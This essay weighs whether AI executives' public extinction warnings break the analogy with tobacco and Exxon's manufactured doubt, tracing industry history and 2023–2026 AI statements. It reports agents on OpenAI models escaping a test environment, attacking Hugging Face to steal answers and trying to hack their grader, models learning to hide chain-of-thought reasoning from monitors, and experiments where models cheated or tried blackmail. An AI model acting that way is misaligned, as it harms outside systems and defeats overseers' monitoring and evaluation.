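# Do AI developers' warnings of catastrophe break the comparison with tobacco companies?

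## What does the comparison with tobacco and oil companies claim?

Manufactured doubt is a paid effort to make strong or settled evidence of harm look uncertain, to delay regulation. American cigarette makers did this for about half a century, and the oil company Exxon later did something similar with climate science. Since at least 2018, people who study AI risks have asked whether AI companies will do the same with evidence about their products. The doubt analogy is the claim that they will, or already do.

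Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, most famously in a joint statement in 2023. The companies also publish evidence of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The disanalogy argument is that the comparison with tobacco companies therefore fails, because tobacco executives spent decades denying the danger of their products, while AI executives warn of it publicly.

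How good the comparison is depends on what the tobacco and oil companies did. The short summary, that they knew and lied, is true but leaves out details that matter for AI.

### The cigarette makers

In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer. *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a review of how industries dispute science, dates the first solid evidence of this link to 1950. In December 1953 the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), they chose to ask for more evidence rather than dispute the findings directly.

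The presidents of Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American also agreed that none of them would compete by hinting that its own cigarettes were less risky than the others', according to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court. Rivals normally have a reason to advertise safety, but a company that did so would have conceded that cigarettes carried risks.

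According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm, convinced tobacco executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, since their money could amplify scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. In 1954, Hill and the executives set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

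On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. "We accept an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility," they declared, and they promised to pay for research by scientists of high standing. They also said they believed their products did no harm to health, although by the Department of Justice's account they had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. AI developers therefore differ from cigarette makers in admitting that their product might kill, not in pledging responsibility and funding research.

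Tobacco companies paid more than $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for them for four decades, denied that nicotine was addictive and attacked scientists who disagreed. Company lawyers directed research programmes designed to yield favourable results, and some of the organisations that produced this research hid their ties to the industry. Staff at British American Tobacco wrote internally that one international committee existed for research "aimed at throwing up a smoke screen". The best-known line, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo, which described doubt as the best means of competing with the facts already in the public's mind.

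The United States sued the tobacco companies under its racketeering law. On 17 August 2006, after a nine-month trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler found most of them liable, but not Liggett, the smallest defendant. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her as saying that those found liable had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years. The D.C. Circuit upheld the liability findings against the manufacturers in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

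This is unusually firm evidence for a claim about corporate motive. A government brief argues one side, but this one relies on more than 4,000 findings of fact, and the companies' own lawyer told the appeals judges that the companies had not challenged any of them. The D.C. Circuit also held that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker means it to mislead. That holding is relevant to any industry that discloses some dangers and keeps quiet about others.

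The tobacco companies' campaign to create doubt began before scientists agreed that smoking was harmful. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence grew from 1953 but that there was no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. During those years the companies acknowledged the growing evidence internally but denied it publicly. Doubt about AI could therefore be manufactured even while experts still disagree about AI. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces many of the cigarette makers' methods to sugar producers, whose research foundation was at work in the 1940s. Such tactics seem to spread easily between industries, which is partly why people expect to see them again.

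### What Exxon's scientists projected

The most exact evidence about oil companies concerns only one, Exxon. In 2015 journalists uncovered internal memos in which Exxon scientists had warned their managers about global warming since the late 1970s. Historians had studied the wording of these documents closely, but nobody had tested the numbers in them until Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*.

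The researchers collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific publications by company scientists from 1982 to 2014. Twelve of these texts contained usable temperature forecasts, sixteen in total. Twelve of the forecasts came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves, mostly with academic partners. The researchers compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, usually up to 2019.

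They made the comparison in two ways. One was simply warming per decade. The other corrected for the fact that a forecaster may understand the climate well and still guess wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. For this they used the "implied transient climate response", roughly the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in radiative forcing)

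Radiative forcing is the extra energy trapped, in watts per square metre, and doubling carbon dioxide produces 3.7. A forecast passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observation included zero. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 forecasts passed, or 10 of 12 if each graph or table counts once, however many emission scenarios it contained. On the corrected measure, the counts were 12 of 16 and 9 of 12. The study's headline range of 63 to 83% runs from the lowest of these pass rates to the highest.

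The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen models by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19, give or take 0.03. Supran and colleagues also computed a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with what happened and anything below zero means worse than assuming no change. On warming per decade, Exxon's own models averaged 72%, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66%.

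In public, the company presented the science as uncertain. A 1988 internal memo set out the aim to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change. Yet none of the company's scientists had ever suggested in these documents that human-caused warming would not occur, and their forecasts ruled out that possibility.

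Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they have an interest in the result. But others can check their comparison with observed temperatures, and the result does not depend on how anyone reads a memo. Geoffrey Supran, the lead author, called it the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's defence in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*. The study is strong evidence of what the company's scientists knew, but weaker evidence of how much the public statements changed policy, which it did not measure.

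Popular accounts tend to omit that Exxon published some of its evidence of the danger before paying to make people doubt it. Five of the twelve documents with forecasts were peer-reviewed papers, and the most accurate forecast, with a skill score of 99%, appeared in a 1985 publication that anyone could read.

### Five parts that can be checked

The history has five parts. A company may show some but not others, so it helps to test each separately.

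| Part of the pattern | What to check | Tobacco | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Did the company's own staff know of the harm? | The companies had documented carcinogens in smoke by 1954 | Exxon's scientists forecast warming about as well as outside scientists did |
| Public denial | Did executives deny the harm or play it down? | They called the link with cancer an open question for over forty years | Chief executives stressed uncertainty until at least 2013 |
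| Funded controversy | Did the company pay others to dispute the evidence? | Over $600 million went to the Tobacco Institute alone | ExxonMobil funded the Cato Institute, which in 2004 revived the story of a 1970s "cooling" scare |
| Continued sale | Did the company go on selling the product? | Yes, with "light" brands that it promoted as less harmful | Yes |
| Delayed regulation | Did rules come later than they otherwise would have? | Very probably, by years or decades | Probably, though the length of the delay is unknown |

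Delay is the hardest part to establish, because it requires a guess about what governments would have done otherwise. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific events, attributes "significant delays" to the industry's disinformation, and the dates make that plausible. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections in 2006. According to the American Lung Association's *10 appalling tobacco facts*, they ran them in newspapers and on television only in 2017 and 2018. That was more than sixty years after the Frank Statement. The courts also refused the government's request that the companies hand over their profits.

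AI developers' public warnings bear on the first two parts of this list. When a chief executive repeats a warning on television, the company is neither keeping the danger private nor denying it. The other three parts could still apply. A company that warns can keep selling its product, regulation can still fail to arrive, and the company's investors and trade groups can still pay for a campaign against the rules.

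### Why the pattern matters for AI

A society corrects a danger in three steps: somebody detects the harm, enough people agree that it is real, and a government or the public acts before the damage is too great to repair. Manufactured doubt interferes with the second step. Doctors had detected the harm of smoking by 1950, but cigarette makers could still keep smokers and legislators from treating the matter as settled. As long as they did, the government had no pressing reason to act.

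The worry applies to AI most directly in the case of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. A government that acts against smoking decades late can still save millions of lives. It may not get that chance with a technology that changes from month to month, and it can't correct its mistake after extinction.

*Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a 2018 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute paper by the risk researcher Seth Baum, is an early and careful statement of the doubt analogy. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans. Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for another purpose, such as protecting a profitable product from regulation. He grants that one statement can be both.

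In 2018 Baum argued that AI companies might come to behave like tobacco companies, not that they already did. Large corporations were building the technology, they would have profits to defend, and they could draw on plenty of existing honest scepticism about the risks. But he found no advertising campaigns against the idea of dangerous superintelligence and few personal attacks on the people who worried about it. A survey he cites had found only two projects that dismissed the risks, out of 45 aiming at human-level general AI.

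Baum also thought such a campaign would work better for AI than it had for cigarettes. Outside doctors studied smoking, but the people best placed to judge an AI system often work for the company that builds it. He likens this to leaving the study of lung cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Climate forecasts rest on fairly simple physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so experts may never reach the kind of consensus that the tobacco industry eventually could not escape. Some AI companies also run the search engines and social networks where people learn about AI.

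When the evidence is thin, a person who doubts the danger may be right, and someone who cites tobacco to dismiss every sceptic is avoiding the argument. Showing that an industry manufactured doubt requires evidence that it funded the sceptics or privately knew of the danger, and preferably both.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues from history that people in an industry will not support regulation against their direct benefit, and gives tobacco representatives as its example. This has had mixed success as a prediction about AI companies. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to a political group that favours AI regulation, and that the group opposed others backed by investors in Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, no cigarette maker in the 1950s paid for a campaign to regulate cigarettes, and AI companies lack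 the united front that tobacco companies prized.

### The disanalogy argument, step by step

Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela appeared on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025. One of them said that an AI company that kept quiet about the dangers could end up like the cigarette companies, which knew of dangers but neither talked about them nor prevented them. Press accounts differ on which of the two said it. The remark implies that openness distinguishes Anthropic from the tobacco companies. But the speaker also said that the cigarette companies failed to prevent the dangers, and talking about dangers does not correct that failure.

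Spelled out, the disanalogy argument runs like this:

1. Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation by keeping people from agreeing that their products were dangerous.
2. To do this, they had to deny in public what they knew in private.
3. The leaders of the main frontier developers say in public that AI carries catastrophic risk, and their companies publish evidence of misalignment.
4. A company that has announced a danger cannot also make the public doubt it.
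5. So frontier developers are not doing what tobacco and oil companies did, and they are not in a position to start.

Premise 1 is well supported for tobacco and plausible for oil. Premise 2 fits the cigarette makers closely. Premise 3 is documented, though the companies differ a good deal in how much they have said and how plainly they have said it.

Most of the problems are in premise 4. Exxon is a partial counterexample. Its scientists published sound forecasts in the 1980s, but this did not stop its chief executive from disputing the science by 2000. Baum foresaw the same split in AI, between researchers who worry about the technology and the corporations employing them, which profess not to. The parallel is imperfect, because the AI warnings come from chief executives speaking to the general public, and a reversal would embarrass them far more than contradicting a technical paper embarrassed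 Exxon. But embarrassment is a weak safeguard against a reversal when a company's revenue depends on the outcome, and a successor may not feel it.

A product can also have more than one danger, though premise 4 refers only to "a danger". A company can warn of extinction and still dispute the evidence that its products hurt somebody this year. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Google owns both YouTube and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have warned of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril accepts that AI executives behave quite differently from tobacco executives, but this does not reassure him, because he regards talk of future catastrophe as a new strategy for escaping regulation, as tobacco companies tried to do. Baum had raised this possibility eight years earlier, so the warnings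 that people now cite against the doubt analogy were already among the things it might predict. He wrote that an AI company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

If denying a danger and warning of it both count as signs of bad faith, no behaviour could clear a company, and evidence can't test the comparison. Asking narrower questions about the warnings avoids this problem.

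### Sincere, accurate, and able to prevent doubt

People who argue about the warnings often mix up three questions. Do the executives sincerely believe the warnings? Are the warnings accurate? And do they prevent doubt by helping the public and governments agree on the danger soon enough to act?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An executive may sincerely believe in a catastrophe that never comes, or may exaggerate to increase sales and turn out to be right by accident. We can judge sincerity by what a company gives up when its warnings and its income conflict. Accuracy is a question for science, and the motives of the person who issues a warning are little help in answering it. When critics accused Anthropic of "safety theater", Amodei replied, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that "some of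 the things just can be verified now" and that others would depend on the future. His reply is a fair answer about accuracy but gives a sceptic little evidence about motive.

The doubt analogy depends on whether the warnings prevent doubt, and this question gets the least attention. A sincere and accurate warning can still fail to prevent it. Listeners may discount the warning because it comes from a company with something to sell, or a rival may contradict it. The clearest case is Exxon, whose scientists believed their forecasts. Most of the forecasts were right and some were in print by 1985, but the public went on doubting for decades.

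## Which AI companies have warned of catastrophe, and what did they say?

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all warned of extinction. Their warnings were blunt in 2023, softened for about two years, and returned in 2026, this time with calls to slow down. Some of the companies that earn the most from AI hardly warned at all.

### From Altman's blog to the 2023 statement

Sam Altman gave his first warning before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his personal blog, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He considered an engineered virus a more certain danger, but thought it would probably leave some people alive. The post describes a machine that wipes out humans without hating them, because its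 goal requires resources that people are using.

In an interview at a conference in June 2015, Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he also said he would put perhaps $100 billion into AI safety research if he were Barack Obama, which suggests the first remark was less flippant than it sounds on its own. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2015, so advertising is a poor explanation for these remarks.

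Eight years later, the heads of the three leading developers expressed the same fear. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other signers included Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, a senior vice-president of Google, and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

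Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers of the statement. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told him that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Hendrycks is unlikely to have meant Altman, who had already voiced his in public. He also said the statement was kept short because a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message and divided experts who disagreed about remedies.

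The drawback of such a short text was that its signers didn't promise to do anything. Two months earlier, in the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few people at the leading AI companies signed that letter, though many signed the later statement about the danger.

Altman went a little further in testimony to the Senate that May, when he called for government regulation and supported licences for makers of the largest models. But Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed the extinction statement when it came out, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon.

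### The softer years

Altman's tone changed first. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best period ever. His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", never mentioned extinction, and the only downside it specified was upheaval in the labour market.

By June 2025, Altman was writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that living through the arrival of superintelligence would probably feel "impressive but manageable", because people adapt to nearly anything and wonders soon become routine. He did not say the danger had gone, and the first step in his plan was to solve the alignment problem, which he defined as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. But a reader of the essay would take this for an engineering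 task on the way to abundance, and would not guess that he had once called the same technology the greatest threat to human existence. That October, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose.

Amodei also changed his emphasis, though less. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 14,000 words on how good the future could be, partly to counter his reputation for predicting doom. But he kept issuing warnings, and in early 2025 he called an international AI summit in Paris a "missed opportunity" because governments there had shown too little urgency.

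The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter, kept a record of what each company had said about extreme risks up to November 2025. The institute campaigns for caution, so its grades are those of an interested judge, but it lists the quotations behind them. It found that:

- Anthropic and its leaders raised extreme risks regularly and without prompting.
- OpenAI did so sometimes. In November 2025 the company still described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", at a time when its chief executive rarely talked that way.
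- Google DeepMind's leaders often discussed the risks in interviews, but the company's own publications rarely did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out.
- xAI published nothing on the subject, although Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014 and put the chance of its going bad at 10 to 20% in 2024.
- Among Chinese developers, Alibaba rarely engaged with the subject. The chief executive of Z.ai signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be built safely.

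The public statements fit two explanations for why the warnings softened. One is that growing companies acquire investors, lawyers and regulators, and a chief executive who talks about extinction makes trouble with all of them. Altman's position on regulation changed along with his tone, and by May 2025 he was telling Congress that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The other explanation is that the executives learned from experience that chatbots mostly did what their users asked, and a person who had expected worse might reasonably relax. In either case, legislators heard much less urgency from Altman in 2025 than in 2023.

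### The warnings return

In "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026, Amodei wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether societies were mature enough to wield it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he also distanced himself from "doomerism", which he believed had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often used exaggerated language. In Glenn Lockwood's extracts from the essay, Amodei forecast more specifically that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

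Most of the 2026 warnings are about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own successors. The fear is that each generation would build the next faster than people could check it. On 4 June Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. But Fortune (2026) quotes the company as supporting a pause only if several well-resourced developers, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms.

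A few days later OpenAI made a similar proposal when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* pointed out that this was in tension with the company's other goals, since the same post listed building an automated AI researcher first among them.

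In July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Most later warnings cite this incident. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

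*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes the signers' warning that AI's capabilities might start to grow so fast that the results would be "beyond our ability to understand or control". The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, the developers' word for slowing gains in capability without halting training. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause but did not want a pause.

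A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533 signatures, almost half the total. OpenAI employees account for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. The other 18 include one from Microsoft and one from Amazon. Google and Meta have far larger staffs, but together they supplied under a quarter of the signatures.

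The 70 comments that signers left show how much they disagreed despite signing the same carefully worded text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow it. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "potentially extreme" and thought it might never be necessary, but wanted the tools ready before a crisis. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

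Altman gave two different messages that week. In a podcast interview published the weekend before the statement, he said that the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes people, had arrived, and that he expected what followed to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). On the Wednesday, he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he added that OpenAI itself had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement.

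*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published on 6 September, is the most technical of the warnings and in some ways the frankest. Pachocki explains that OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while they work, and that this check is becoming less useful for three reasons. The reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and actions that trainers have to supervise, and supervision can teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

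Pachocki also warned that training methods can fail. Rewarding a model for good behaviour works in the average case but can fail in situations the training did not cover. Starting from well-behaved patterns in the training data also works at first, but if developers push the model hard enough towards difficult goals, it may learn to bend its good principles to fit them. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed responsibly for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

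He also wrote that the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. On the same day, OpenAI published a post reporting that its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The company acknowledged in the post that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

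### A resignation at Anthropic

Two days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. According to Nolan's (2026) summary in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they raced to get there first because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly as they would.

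Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking the work.

Researchers, mostly from OpenAI, had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time current colleagues agreed in public, which was unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clearly on track to have one.

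Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. He thought researchers had no reliable way to align the systems, only methods that nudged them towards better behaviour. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

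Hubinger's number is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past extinctions, but it is not eccentric. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei published his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He begins with the benefits of AI: cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, faster growth, and a revival of democracy. He then gives two reasons why he has come to think that developers must improve their models more slowly.

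Amodei's first reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He noted that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

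His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult for competitors and would need government support.
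3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that step is a commitment to let others watch it. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage, and that the United States would keep its lead.

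He signed the extinction statement in 2023, but he says the extra time from slowing down then would have been of little use. The models of 2023, he argues, could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying them to prevent later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His position is coherent, and it can be tested in a way that the 2023 statement could not, because he has now said it is time to slow down and has no obvious grounds for saying later that it is too early.

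Amodei's rivals agreed within hours or days. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Hassabis that the essay "points towards the right path forward". Altman went on to say that the public was right to be afraid. By the middle of September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly supported a slower pace, which none of them had asked for in the 2023 extinction statement.

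### The executives who do not warn

Frontier developers are only part of the AI industry. At the end of 2024, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology companies, and most of them had profited from the AI boom. Musk was then the only serving leader of a very large technology company who had explicitly said that AI threatened human existence. The other leaders mostly promised large benefits and described the risks as manageable, or avoided the subject. Some of their companies have since changed their position.

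| Company | Earlier position | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, its chief executive, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023 and said that he had never worried about it | Huang argued against slowing down and against new regulation |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016; LeCun called talk of extinction "complete B.S." in 2024 | Its chief scientist and dozens of colleagues signed the July statement |
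| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, its chief executive, was "not at all worried" in 2023 about human-level AI arriving, though his chief technology officer signed the extinction statement | Nadella endorsed wider outside testing in an internal memo and warned that companies must take time over safety |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 | One employee appeared among the first day's signers in July |

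The change at Meta came from its scientists, and Zuckerberg issued no warning alongside it. LeCun, who has left the company, has not changed his mind. He responded to Amodei's essay by recalling that people in 2019 had called a model too dangerous to release, and wrote that everyone should make fun of them.

Huang gave the most direct reply at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, where Amodei also spoke, advising AI companies to "run as fast as you can". The Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), reported that he told them to hold back each product until they knew it was safe and to stop begging the government to intervene. Holding back products doesn't address either of Amodei's reasons, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and recursive self-improvement happens inside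 a company before it releases anything.

Nvidia makes most of the chips on which developers train large models, so a slowdown would threaten its sales. But Huang has said much the same since 2023, and there is no sign that he privately believes otherwise, so his doubt does not meet the definition of manufactured doubt. It may still have some of the same effects. The day before the conference, Donald Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at another event, and said over the speakerphone that the growing concern about AI was a "hoax". The public could therefore hear the president and a leading chip supplier dismiss the danger, without any frontier developer having to deny it.

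### What executives fear in private

Coxon's second accusation got less attention than his resignation. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes the passage, which names nobody. Marks similarly wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. The Axios reporters had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them increasingly frightened. Hendrycks had described similar private worries in 2023.

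If this is right, people inside AI companies think the product is more dangerous than the companies' public statements suggest, as people inside tobacco companies did. That weakens the case for contrasting AI executives' candour with tobacco executives' silence. It also weakens the view that the warnings are sales talk, because an executive who exaggerated a danger for publicity would be less worried in private than in public.

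The gap between what insiders believed and what the company told the public was much wider at the cigarette makers than at Anthropic. The cigarette makers told the public the opposite of what they knew about carcinogens in smoke. At Anthropic, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and in the same week Amodei, the chief executive, wrote about loss of control and a swarm that could take over the internet. Readers might find Amodei's version less alarming, but they would not conclude from it that the technology was safe.

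The view of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to determine because his public statements differ so much. Within a single week in July 2026, they could support either answer to whether he thought the next few years would be dangerous. His private opinion may have been steadier, or it may have changed too.

The episode most like the cigarette makers' conduct took place in 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm, so he invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg wanted something like the cigarette companies' 1953 agreement not to compete on safety, but Musk continued his warnings.

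The cigarette makers could also keep their staff's knowledge inside the company for a long time, and much of what the public knows about it came out through the courts. Hubinger published his estimate under his own name, within about a day of Coxon's post, while working for Anthropic. As long as employees can do that, what executives say publicly cannot differ much from what their researchers believe without somebody pointing it out.

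## What evidence against their own models have AI developers published?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published experiments in which their own models cheated, hid information or tried blackmail. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also published reports of real incidents, in some of which its agents broke into other organisations' computers. Philip Morris had evidence against its own product in the early 1980s and handled it very differently.

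### What Philip Morris did with its nicotine research

In April 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist who had studied how drugs affect animals, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. He described the work under oath in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, as a government witness in the racketeering case. The company wanted a substitute that would affect the brain as nicotine does without harming the heart. The whole programme was based on the assumption that people smoke mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain, and DeNoble never heard anyone at the company seriously challenge it.

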